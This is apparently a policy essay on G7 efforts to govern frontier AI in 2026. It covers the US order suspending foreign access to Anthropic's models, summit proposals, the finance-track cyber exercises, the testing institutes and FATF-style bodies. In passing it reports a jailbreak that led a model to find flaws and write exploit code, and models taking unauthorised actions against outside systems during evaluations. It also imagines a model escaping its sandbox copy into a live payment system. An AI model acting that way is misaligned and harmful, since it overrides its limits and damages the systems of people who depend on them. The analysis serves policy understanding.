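France took over the G7 presidency in January 2026 and at first continued much of Canada's work to encourage AI adoption. Three days before the leaders met at Evian, the United States ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two newest models. The other members now had to ask whether they could count on access to the best American models.

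### The digital ministers' declaration of 29 May

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May and listed secure AI first among four priorities (G7, 2026). They recognised that people could misuse AI to carry out cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The leaders had not mentioned these risks at Kananaskis. But the ministers promised a "pro-innovation approach" to them and asked nothing new of developers.

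The leaders' main new plan on AI risk was to start discussions on how to compare risk assessments. The OECD would take part, along with members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies that test AI. This could be useful because OpenAI rates dangerous models "High" or "Critical" and other companies use their own scales, so a government can't easily tell whether two companies' ratings describe the same danger.

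The ministers gave more space to other subjects. They supported a shared vocabulary for how "open" an AI model is and a tool to help small firms judge whether they are ready to use AI. They also agreed on principles for protecting children online. AI's energy use was a sticking point with the United States, according to Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact*. In the final text, the ministers acknowledge that digital technologies use increasing amounts of energy and natural resources, but they do not mention emissions or climate change. In the University of Toronto's copy, the energy passage still has two stray closing brackets, of the kind negotiators put around unsettled wording.

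The ministers did not discuss who should have access to frontier models. They probably saw no need to, since foreign customers could still buy most of what American AI companies sold to the public.

### The American order of 12 June

The argument over access began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the Trump administration planned a voluntary reporting system for advanced models but delayed it because the president did not want to threaten America's lead over China. Trump signed a slimmer executive order on 2 June. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, points out that the order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,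 or permitting requirement" for new models.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. This was consistent with American export rules, which have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country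 as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same.

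Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, but its comparison with other models is specific enough for outsiders to check. The order deprived legitimate users of a useful tool, and if the comparison is right, it took very little capability away from attackers, who could have used the other models.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in *Lawfare*, called the order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". The Center for American Progress accepts that action against the models may have been legitimate, but objects to one president controlling releases without public rules. The other G7 governments objected specifically to the order's lack of any distinction between allies and adversaries, which meant that a French hospital lost access on the same terms as a hostile intelligence service.

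### Who came to lunch on 17 June

The leaders had already planned to discuss AI on the last day of the summit, over a working lunch on its "safe, rapid and effective deployment". The guest list included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It also included the heads of Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn, Japan's Sakana AI and Britain's Synthesia, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). An Indian company also took part.

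*G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton 2026) counts the Evian session as only the second formal one between leaders and company heads at a G7 summit. The first was with internet executives at Deauville in 2011, also under a French presidency. Kirton hoped the executives would persuade Trump that the United States could not secure its own systems without help from G7 partners, and that companies would rather have one coordinated set of rules than eight separate ones. The access order was a Commerce Department letter, not an executive order signed by Trump, as Kirton describes it.

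*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) attributes the national companies' presence to the other members' wish not to depend entirely on American suppliers, which seems right. The order can't have been the original reason, since it came on the Friday before the summit opened on Monday, and the hosts had presumably sent the invitations by then. But it made an existing worry much more urgent. The companies also had commercial reasons to attend. Cohere, which had bought the German firm Aleph Alpha earlier in the year, wanted to extend its "sovereign AI" partnerships to the whole G7.

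These companies could not have replaced what Anthropic had switched off. Black Forest Labs is best known for generating images and Synthesia for generating video, and neither sells anything like Mythos. Mistral and Cohere build general-purpose language models, but the Center for American Progress says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead the field. Governments that brought their own companies to Evian were showing that they wanted domestic alternatives in some years' time.

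### Four proposals, from behind closed doors and in public

Two people told CNBC anonymously that Amodei and Hassabis proposed at the lunch that the United States lead a coalition of countries in setting common rules for AI (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). According to the article's headline, Canada said yes. According to the same article, Altman called for an international forum on testing, and no binding commitments emerged.

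Macron made the French case publicly that afternoon in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026). He said that AI had to be regulated internationally, and presented this as the next step after the Global Partnership on AI. Democracies would build "a platform for discussion and cooperation" on the risks of AI, with common standards and shared information about security. Ministers were to finalise the work in September. One aim was to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and people who might use them for attacks. But Macron insisted that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies," a remark fairly clearly aimed at the United States after the events of the previous Friday.

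The leaders also discussed the "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models. Macron expected progress on broader access within weeks, according to Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026).

| Proposal | Put forward by | What it would do | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition | Amodei and Hassabis | Shape international rules and standards | Two anonymous sources told CNBC |
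| Testing forum | Altman | Bring countries together on testing | News reports |
| Platform of democracies | Macron | Set common standards and share security information | Macron's press conference |
| Trusted partners scheme | Discussed among leaders | Give other countries access to advanced American models | News reports |

The proposals are compatible in principle, since a coalition could run a testing forum and reward its members with access to models. But they differ over who would be in charge. Amodei and Hassabis would give the lead to the United States, which has jurisdiction over most frontier developers. That is realistic, and may be the only arrangement Washington would join, but it would leave the other members relying on the government that had just cut off their access. Macron did not say who would lead the platform. Altman's forum would require the least agreement among governments,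 because they can agree on how to test a model and still disagree about whether to release it.

Macron told reporters that the platform was "exactly what we have agreed upon", but none of the texts the leaders adopted mentions such a platform. He may have described the mood at lunch fairly, though as host he had good reason to present the summit as a success.

### What the leaders put in writing

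The leaders unanimously adopted nine statements, on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling. None was devoted to AI, although the leaders had issued a separate statement on AI the year before. Reports that they had pledged closer coordination on frontier AI are based mainly on three sentences in the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026).

The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" from AI, including in the financial sector. The ministers were to coordinate with financial supervisors and with representatives of banks and technology companies, and to consider the effects on productivity and jobs. The leaders also asked the G7 cyber expert group, which is part of the finance track, to share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate". They encouraged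 more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and other institutions in existing G7 groups.

The leaders had a reason to start with finance: banks are obvious targets for anyone with a model that finds software flaws, and the finance track already had a group of cyber experts who could begin at once. But in this passage the leaders gave the digital ministers no task, set no deadline, and did not mention access or the institutes that test frontier models. They asked technology companies to talk to finance ministers, but asked nothing of them as developers. The request to the cyber experts is the most practical of the three, because people who defend banks can act on a warning about a particular kind of attack even if their governments agree on nothing else.

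In the same statement, the leaders called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions". They were writing about energy and fertiliser after the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz. Nothing suggests that they meant AI models, but the United States signed the statement five days after the order to Anthropic.

Bitter overstates the summit's results on AI by quoting the leaders as agreeing to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. The words come from the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), where the leaders observe that scientific knowledge and policymaking benefit from these things and give the purpose as "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". They promise to support such research with others. This could lead to better studies of how chatbots affect teenagers, but it does not commit any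 government to share test results on whether a model can write cyberattacks or help someone make a pathogen.

### How access returned, and for whom

Anthropic regained permission to offer its models through talks with the American government, in which the G7 had no visible part. In a letter of 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic restored access for a group of American organisations. The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day.

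Foreign organisations in Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 after the export controls had formally ended. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to expand access to them. This delay matters more for the G7 than the return of Fable 5, because Mythos was the version with fewer safeguards, which security teams wanted to use to find flaws in their own systems.

In return, Anthropic changed its product and promised the American government a good deal:

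- It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier stops it in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests.
- It will give American officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for government testing.

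Anthropic made no matching promises to the other G7 governments, but it proposed a common scale they could use to rate how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much more a technique lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same things. A government that had accepted such a scale in June would have found it harder to justify the order, or would at least have had to explain itself.

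The government stayed involved in releases after the order ended. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of customers at the government's request, and reportedly received approval for a broad release on 8 July. By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The administration finalised a voluntary framework for frontier models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) pointed out in October that outsiders could not tell whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

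Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the United States had reviewed them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. A senior American official explained the request by saying "Because they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

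Britain, a close US ally with what Bloomberg describes as the world's best-funded government AI body, lost early access to at least one model, and the restriction ended when the US government reversed its position. The British institute had been testing models under voluntary arrangements with the companies, so it had no right to demand access.

The trusted partners scheme for countries does not appear to exist. American officials and companies also use the phrase for approved organisations, which causes some confusion. By September a "trusted partner" programme was letting selected companies use advanced models before the public, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described widespread uncertainty about how it worked. A foreign bank might conceivably get a place in such a programme, but that would not give its government any say over the rules. Access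 was still under American control when the G7's digital ministers returned to frontier model security on 20 October.

### Access as a club good

Access to a frontier model meets the two conditions for a club good fairly well. A developer can exclude outsiders by closing their accounts, and one member's use takes little away from another's while there is enough computing power. The June order exposed a practical limit on exclusion, because Anthropic could not exclude people by nationality without excluding everyone. It can exclude organisations much more easily because it knows who its business customers are, and this is how the lists of trusted partners work.

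A country outside the club would have less time to secure its own software. Suppose an American bank and a French bank run the same commercial payment software, and each has also written some of its own code. Only the American bank has Mythos. If it finds a flaw in the shared software, it can tell the supplier, which repairs it for both banks. But nobody uses Mythos to check the French bank's own code. Once attackers have a model of similar ability, they can look for the flaws that remain there, while the American bank has had months to fix its own.

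The White House's stated reason for its September request closely fits this example: it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners. That is a sensible priority for an American official, but it means that an ally's systems remain unrepaired for some time after American systems have been fixed, and the ally does not decide how long.

The United States controls nearly all of this benefit, and how much power that gives it depends on other countries' alternatives. Suppose a country values access to the best American model at 100 a year, in any unit, and the best model available without American permission at 70. To get the American model, it would accept conditions such as buying American chips or softening a regulation, as long as their total burden was no more than 30. If it could raise the value of its alternative to 90, the United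 States could extract at most 10. A national AI company can therefore be worth supporting even if it never catches up with Anthropic, provided the support costs less than the concessions it avoids.

There is little evidence that the United States used access to extract anything from its allies in 2026. The June order covered allies and adversaries alike and also cut off American customers, so it seems unlikely that it was meant to put pressure on France. But governments have to plan for what a supplier could do. The United States can also deal with them one at a time, as it did with Britain, which gives them little chance to bargain together.

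Cutting off foreign access also weakens American leverage. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that removing the best models from all foreign use showed that the strategy behind the administration's AI export programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers". A Brookings commentary similarly argued that the order had strengthened the case for AI sovereignty in many parts of the world. Every customer that switches to a non-American supplier reduces American revenue and will worry less about the next threat to cut off access.

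### The middle powers' alternative and Pax Silica

Canada had announced a plan before the order, in early June, to help middle powers and like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies, according to ABC News. Middle powers are countries with substantial resources but far less weight than the United States or China. The announcement came a few days after Trump's earlier executive order. On the way to Evian, Prime Minister Mark Carney said the Anthropic affair showed a need to "build out and diversify", and argued in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI".

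The two remarks point to different policies. A country can seek secure access to American models, or build its own and worry less about access. Canada seems to have wanted both, if it did support the US-led coalition at lunch. Bitter thinks the G7's other non-American members also want both, and doubts whether they can keep pursuing both. The two policies are compatible in the short run, because a new model takes years to build and Canadian firms need something to use in the meantime. They would conflict later if Washington made access conditional on buying American, or if governments spent so much on American services that their own companies had too few customers.

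European governments were moving in the same direction. In June, the European Commission presented a package on technological sovereignty that included plans to support European AI. Bitter's evidence of a wider effort is more mixed, because two of the programmes in the essay, France's PROQCIMA and Britain's ProQure, are for quantum computing and would not give a ministry a replacement if it lost access to an American language model.

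The main objection to this is scale, because the United States invests far more in AI. Pooling money would help middle powers, but their models would probably still lag behind American ones. A model that is a year behind may be adequate for summarising patient records, and the US government couldn't cut off access to it. The lag is more serious for defending a power grid, because the attackers may have the newer model. Middle powers therefore have good reason to build their own models for everyday use, but they will still need an agreement with the United States about the most dangerous capabilities.

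The United States leads Pax Silica, a group it started in December 2025 to secure the supply of materials and equipment for AI, such as minerals and chips. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom, so the group's membership only partly overlaps with the G7's. In August 2026 the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

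The United States and its partners in Pax Silica depend on each other. South Korea makes memory chips that American data centres need, and Japan makes materials and machines for chip factories, so the United States would hurt itself by shutting either out. Japan could in theory threaten to withhold its exports to bargain for access to frontier models, but the threat would be hard to believe because its own AI companies depend on the chips made with them.

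## Ministers' work after Evian and proposals for a permanent body

The leaders at Evian asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to look into the risks of AI. In the finance track, such requests have little effect until the deputies, the senior officials who prepare the ministers' meetings, turn them into specific tasks. The deputies discussed running crisis exercises on the most advanced AI models, and the ministers approved the idea in Bangkok in October, 120 days after the leaders' request.

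### From Evian to Bangkok

The finance ministers and central bank governors met on 15 October 2026, around the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told reporters about the exercises, according to *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026). In these tabletop exercises, officials will talk through an imaginary crisis and decide what they would do at each stage. A Japanese finance ministry official told Reuters that the scenarios would involve AI-driven cyberattacks and that the authorities would use the results to revise their crisis manuals. Private banks may take part in some of the exercises.

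The French presidency was vaguer, writing in its communiqué that the ministers had "discussed" how frontier models affect cyber risk in finance and how to strengthen their collective preparedness. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7* treats this as only partial confirmation of an earlier *Financial Times* report about the exercises. Officials had not announced a date for the exercises, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The plan is probably real, since a minister announced it on the record, but it is easier to drop than a written commitment with a deadline.

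On 31 August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks that could spread across borders, warned finance ministers about frontier AI in the *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bailey called the cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for global finance and asked firms to prepare for attacks that disrupt several of them at once. In October, the IMF reported that software suppliers had barely managed to fix a flaw before attackers exploited it in more than 70 percent of cases in 2026, up 20 percentage points from a year earlier. Hackers who reportedly used advanced AI tools had also exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people in attacks on South Korean banks.

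An exercise also requires very little agreement. Members can rehearse a response to an attack while disagreeing about whether to regulate the model used in it, and AI companies do not have to do anything. Exercises therefore suit a divided group, but they can only improve the response to an attack, not make an attacker less likely to obtain a dangerous model.

They could still expose serious weaknesses. In May, Sweden's financial supervisor reported that many of the 50 banks, insurers and other financial firms it examined fell short of the EU's rules on digital resilience, with gaps in their crisis and recovery plans, according to Colliander. Sweden is outside the G7, but the same rules apply to banks in France, Germany and Italy.

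### The two groups of cyber specialists

The Cyber Expert Group, which the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors set up in 2015, is the obvious body to run the exercises. It has rehearsed for cross-border attacks several times, most recently on 18 May 2026, when it simulated a large attack across the G7 countries, as EconoTimes reports. In a statement on AI that HM Treasury (2025) published in October 2025, the group encouraged governments to monitor the technology, work with companies and universities, and deal with new cyber risks early. This advice is uncontroversial, and a finance ministry might follow it without changing what it does.

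An exercise forces people to make choices, and AI changes which ones they face. Suppose a supplier takes 14 days to repair a flaw in its payment software and banks take another 10 to install the repair. If attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, the banks are protected six days before an attack is possible. If a model cuts the attackers' work to three days, the banks are exposed for 21 days. A supervisor then has to decide whether to let them keep running software that criminals can break into or tell them to switch off a payment system that millions of people use. It is much better to have debated that decision in an exercise before it has to be made.

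The other group of specialists, the Cybersecurity Working Group, brings together national cybersecurity agencies. Italy started it during its 2024 G7 presidency. The French agency ANSSI hosted the group's meeting in Paris on 27 May 2026, where members discussed threats to critical infrastructure and how to share information (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

The group's most practical work on AI concerns software components. A software bill of materials is a list of everything that went into a program. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, a company with such a list can see within minutes whether it is affected. In 2025 the group published a shared vision for extending these lists to AI, in work led by the German and Italian agencies. A list for an AI system would also have to identify the model, its version and the data used to train it.

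The list can show a bank that a customer service tool it bought from one company runs on another company's model. The bank needs to know this if researchers find a way around that model's safeguards. But the list doesn't describe how the model behaves, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it overnight. The guidance is also voluntary, and it will matter most if large buyers start to demand these lists from their suppliers.

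### The digital ministers' statement of 20 October

The digital ministers discussed frontier models again in an online session five days after the Bangkok meeting. The session ended with a chair's statement rather than an agreed declaration. Japan's communications ministry announced the results the next day with a provisional translation, which 春夏冬 quotes at length.

Besides misuse, the statement covers the risk of people losing control of a model. The Hiroshima code of 2023 had touched on this risk by listing models that copy themselves. By October 2026 the danger was less hypothetical because, according to Martin, advanced models had taken unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute. It is useful that the G7 chair now treats loss of control as a subject for ministers, but the statement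 sets no test for recognising it.

The ministers discussed "appropriate" measures for developers to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. The code already asked for this in 2023. The observation that members' approaches are converging seems new. The subjects their rules cover may be converging, but it is harder to believe that the rules themselves are, since the EU's are binding and the White House had not yet published its voluntary framework a month earlier. The reference to "providers" who place models on the market also sounds like the EU's AI Act, but the wording of a translation is weak evidence of who drafted which parts.

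The statement's passage on information goes further, saying that G7 members need a coordinated approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about risks and incidents. To follow through, they would have to agree on what an incident is, who reports it and how quickly. The code left these questions open, and they are still unsettled.

The French text favours existing organisations over new ones. It lists what the G7 could use, with the voluntary cooperation of developers and independent experts: the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code and the work of the institute network, international and European standards bodies, and an OECD working party on AI governance. 春夏冬 points out that this suits Japan, which started the Hiroshima process and would have to compete for influence over the design of any new institution. Japan's minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered to cooperate with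 the other members and the OECD on risk assessment and information sharing.

The one new body in the statement is a dedicated high-level group that would help the G7's separate tracks coordinate, including during serious, fast-moving events that affect several of them. The statement presents the group only as one of several options members could consider. This is much less than the platform of democracies that President Macron had expected ministers to finalise in September.

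### One bank outage and four channels

An example illustrates the case for a high-level group. Suppose payments stop one morning at a French bank, and soon afterwards at an Italian and a Canadian one. All three use the same payment software, and its supplier has assigned an American frontier model to find and repair flaws in it. The model was supposed to work on a copy, but it found a way into the live system, tried out an attack there and corrupted the payment records. Nobody knows this yet, and the banks suspect criminals or a hostile state.

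The statement's footnotes list four existing G7 channels, and each would have part of the story.

| Channel | Who takes part | What they could find out on the first day | What they would probably be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Officials who deal with AI policy | Who built the model and what the developer has published about its tests | Which banks have stopped, and that a model is involved |
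| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies | How someone or something got into the payment software | Whether the banks can still pay one another |
| Cyber Expert Group | Finance ministries, central banks and supervisors | Which payments failed and which banks are short of cash | The cause |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Officials in the foreign affairs track | Whether a foreign government seems to be behind it | Evidence that it was an accident |

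If officials in each channel act only on the information they have, they can make things worse. Supervisors might tell other banks to disconnect from the three that failed, which would spread the disruption. Diplomats might start preparing to accuse a foreign government. The AI officials know the right people at the developer but would have no reason to contact them.

Information can already cross between channels, but slowly. With eight parties and four channels, there are 32 offices. If the Italian cybersecurity agency discovers that a model caused the damage, it can tell its Canadian counterpart, which can tell Canada's central bank. Either step can fail because someone is in a meeting or isn't sure they are allowed to share. A government that coordinates well at home therefore already gets much of the benefit that a high-level group would provide. The group would mainly add speed and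 someone responsible for combining the information.

It would not solve the harder problem of getting the most important evidence, the record of what the model did. The software supplier and the American developer hold that record, and neither belongs to any of the four channels. The EU might obtain it, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. The American government has its own arrangements with developers. Canada and Japan would probably have to ask for it. California's reporting law might not help, because an outage that injures nobody could fall outside its narrow definition of an incident.

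A high-level group would be worth having if it were small, met rarely and could call a meeting within hours. Much of the benefit would come from simple preparation, such as agreeing on the definition of an incident and keeping a list of contacts who can be reached even at weekends. The finance track's planned exercises would be a good way to test whether the four channels can work together, if the finance ministries invite the other three.

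### Canada's technology stability board

Canada has proposed something more ambitious, an international "technology stability board". Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke with G7 counterparts about the board on 22 September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Solomon said it would evaluate AI models before their release. He had also raised AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday. This was a clear change from 2025, when he played down warnings about AI. The article mentions global alarm in recent weeks over the dangers of AI to humans.

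The proposed board is modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Prime Minister Mark Carney, who chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, had said a week earlier that a similar body for technology would make sense. The comparison has some appeal. The G7 created the FSB's predecessor in 1999, and the G20 enlarged it after the financial crisis, so a project begun by a small group came to include China and India. The FSB's recommendations have no legal force, but national authorities have turned many of them into rules for banks.

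The Financial Stability Board looks for weaknesses in the financial system, coordinates rules and checks whether members have adopted them. It does not do what Solomon described, since it does not examine a bank's new product and decide whether customers may have it. A body that evaluated models before release would need early access to them, people able to test them and some influence over what happens after a bad result. It would most resemble a drug regulator, and countries have rarely given that kind of power to an international organisation.

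The timing was also awkward, because the White House was delaying British tests of new American models that month. An administration that hesitated to let a close ally test the models was unlikely to let an international board do so. It soon changed its mind about Britain, which slightly improves the proposal's chances, though they remain poor. A board that only compared national test results and warned governments about new dangers would be closer to Carney's analogy and easier for Washington to accept.

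Neither Canada's board nor the high-level group appears to exist yet. Governments have continued to cooperate in smaller groups. Solomon was in London on 13 October when Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their AI security partnership, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Japan and France discussed AI security in Tokyo on 5 November at their first ICT policy dialogue in almost two years, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026). Two governments can cooperate this way without waiting for the six other G7 participants, but this does not change the division among the G7's four channels.

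### The network of testing institutes

An international body that evaluates models would probably depend on the institutes that already do so. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the Bletchley Park summit, and other governments followed. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not become individual founding members.

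In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. They dropped the word "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had dropped it from theirs earlier that year. The new name describes the work fairly accurately, because the members have worked together mostly on how to measure things.

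Their first joint test, in 2024, was a pilot led by American, British and Singaporean experts. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. The main lesson was that small differences in testing method could change the results.

If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20 percent of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will usually report failure. A tester who allows ten, and counts the task as solved if any attempt works, has an 89 percent chance of reporting success (1 − 0.8¹⁰, assuming the attempts are independent). Two governments could therefore test the same model on the same task and, without either making a mistake, disagree about whether it is harmless or dangerous.

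Singapore led a larger exercise in 2025 on whether safeguards work in different languages. Participants tested two models in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model judged the answers. The safeguards' strength varied by language and type of harm, and the AI judge was not equally reliable in all cases. A country whose citizens don't mainly use English may therefore learn little from a developer's own tests about how the model treats its citizens.

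A third exercise dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cybersecurity. The testers concentrated on finding problems with the testing methods rather than ranking the models. That was sensible at such an early stage, but ministers could not learn from the exercise whether a particular agent was safe to release.

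The network has no power to obtain a model, stop a release or make a company respond to a result. The multilingual exercise, in which the United States did not take part, used two open-weight models that anyone can download. To test an unreleased model, the institutes need the developer's permission. They also need their governments to allow it, as Britain discovered in September. The network's strength is its people, who know how to run these tests and have practised doing so together, and any board that had to start without them would lose years.

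### What the Financial Action Task Force had

The most encouraging precedent for a permanent body is the Financial Action Task Force, because the G7 founded it and it changed laws around the world without a treaty. The leaders created it at their Paris summit in July 1989 because they were worried about the profits of the drug trade. They asked its 16 members (the G7 countries, eight others and the European Commission) to study how to stop money laundering. The group published 40 recommendations in April 1990. Its small secretariat works at the OECD in Paris, as do the staff who support the G7's AI work.

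The task force recommended that countries make money laundering a crime and legally require banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. An outsider could check most of this by reading a country's laws and visiting a few banks. The task force revised the recommendations several times and extended them to cover the financing of terrorism after the attacks of September 2001.

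The Financial Action Task Force then checked its own members through mutual evaluations. Experts from other countries study a government's laws, interview officials and bankers, and write a report, which the whole membership discusses before publication. Since 2013 the evaluators have graded each country both on its laws and on whether they work. Governments dislike bad grades, and the ministry responsible has to explain them at home.

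The task force put much heavier pressure on non-members. In June 2000 it published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including the Bahamas, Liechtenstein and Russia, then a G8 member. It eventually listed 23 in all. Members told their banks to take special care with business from these places, and many banks avoided it. By October 2006 all 23 had changed enough to come off the list. The task force still publishes lists. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the IMF estimated in 2021 that a country on the "grey list" of places under increased monitoring loses capital inflows worth 7.6 percent of its GDP on average.

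The results are less impressive if the aim is to reduce crime. In 2022 the task force found that 76 percent of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent a decade earlier, but that many were much worse at making those laws work. Countries on the early lists could also fairly complain that they were being punished under rules they had not helped write.

Some of what the task force had in 1990 already exists for AI. The OECD can supply a secretariat, and the testing institutes have technical experts who could act as reviewers. The code of conduct is a reasonable first draft of the standards, but it addresses companies and lacks thresholds, so a reviewer would struggle to grade anyone against it. G7 governments have not agreed that they should put its contents into law. Compliance would also be harder to check than in banking, where an inspector can see whether a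 customer's identity is on file, because the institutes are still working out how to get the same score when they test the same model twice.

The bigger difference is in how much pressure the G7 can apply. Almost every country needs access to banks in New York, London or Frankfurt, so the G7 could penalize any place that ignored the recommendations. The closest equivalents in AI are advanced chips and the best models, and the United States controls most of that access by itself. It could put pressure on a small country that sheltered a reckless developer, but the leading developers are in the United States and China, the two countries hardest to pressure.

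The task force had trouble with powerful members too. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for failing to find out who really owned companies. Peer review did prompt a change, but it took years. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix the problem, and the task force raised the grade in 2024. In 2025, within months of taking office, a new administration undid much of the change when the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners.

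A realistic AI version would therefore begin with a measure that governments can carry out themselves and others can check without testing a model, such as incident reporting. The G7 could recommend that each member name an authority to receive reports of serious AI incidents, set a deadline for developers to file them, and share what it learns with the other members. Reviewers could quickly check whether a country had done the first two. The United States might still refuse to put such duties into federal law, but California already has a version of them, and American banks have as much to lose from the next outage as French banks do.

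## The Paris Call of November 2026: governments and companies sign together

On 9 November 2026, less than three weeks after the G7's digital ministers had discussed frontier models without agreeing on a joint text, President Macron held a session with about 50 heads of government, company executives and researchers, many of them attending by video. It took place on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation (Élysée, *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix*, 2026). Macron convened it under an initiative called Global Tech Thinkers, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), so it was not a G7 meeting, even though France still held the G7 presidency.

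The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has no legal force. Governments and companies signed the same text, whereas in the Hiroshima process governments wrote a code and companies then decided whether to follow it.

### Why France went outside the G7

The French government does not seem to have explained this choice publicly, but the most likely reason is the G7's consensus rule. The chair's statement in October contained only a list of options instead of the platform that Macron had announced at Evian.

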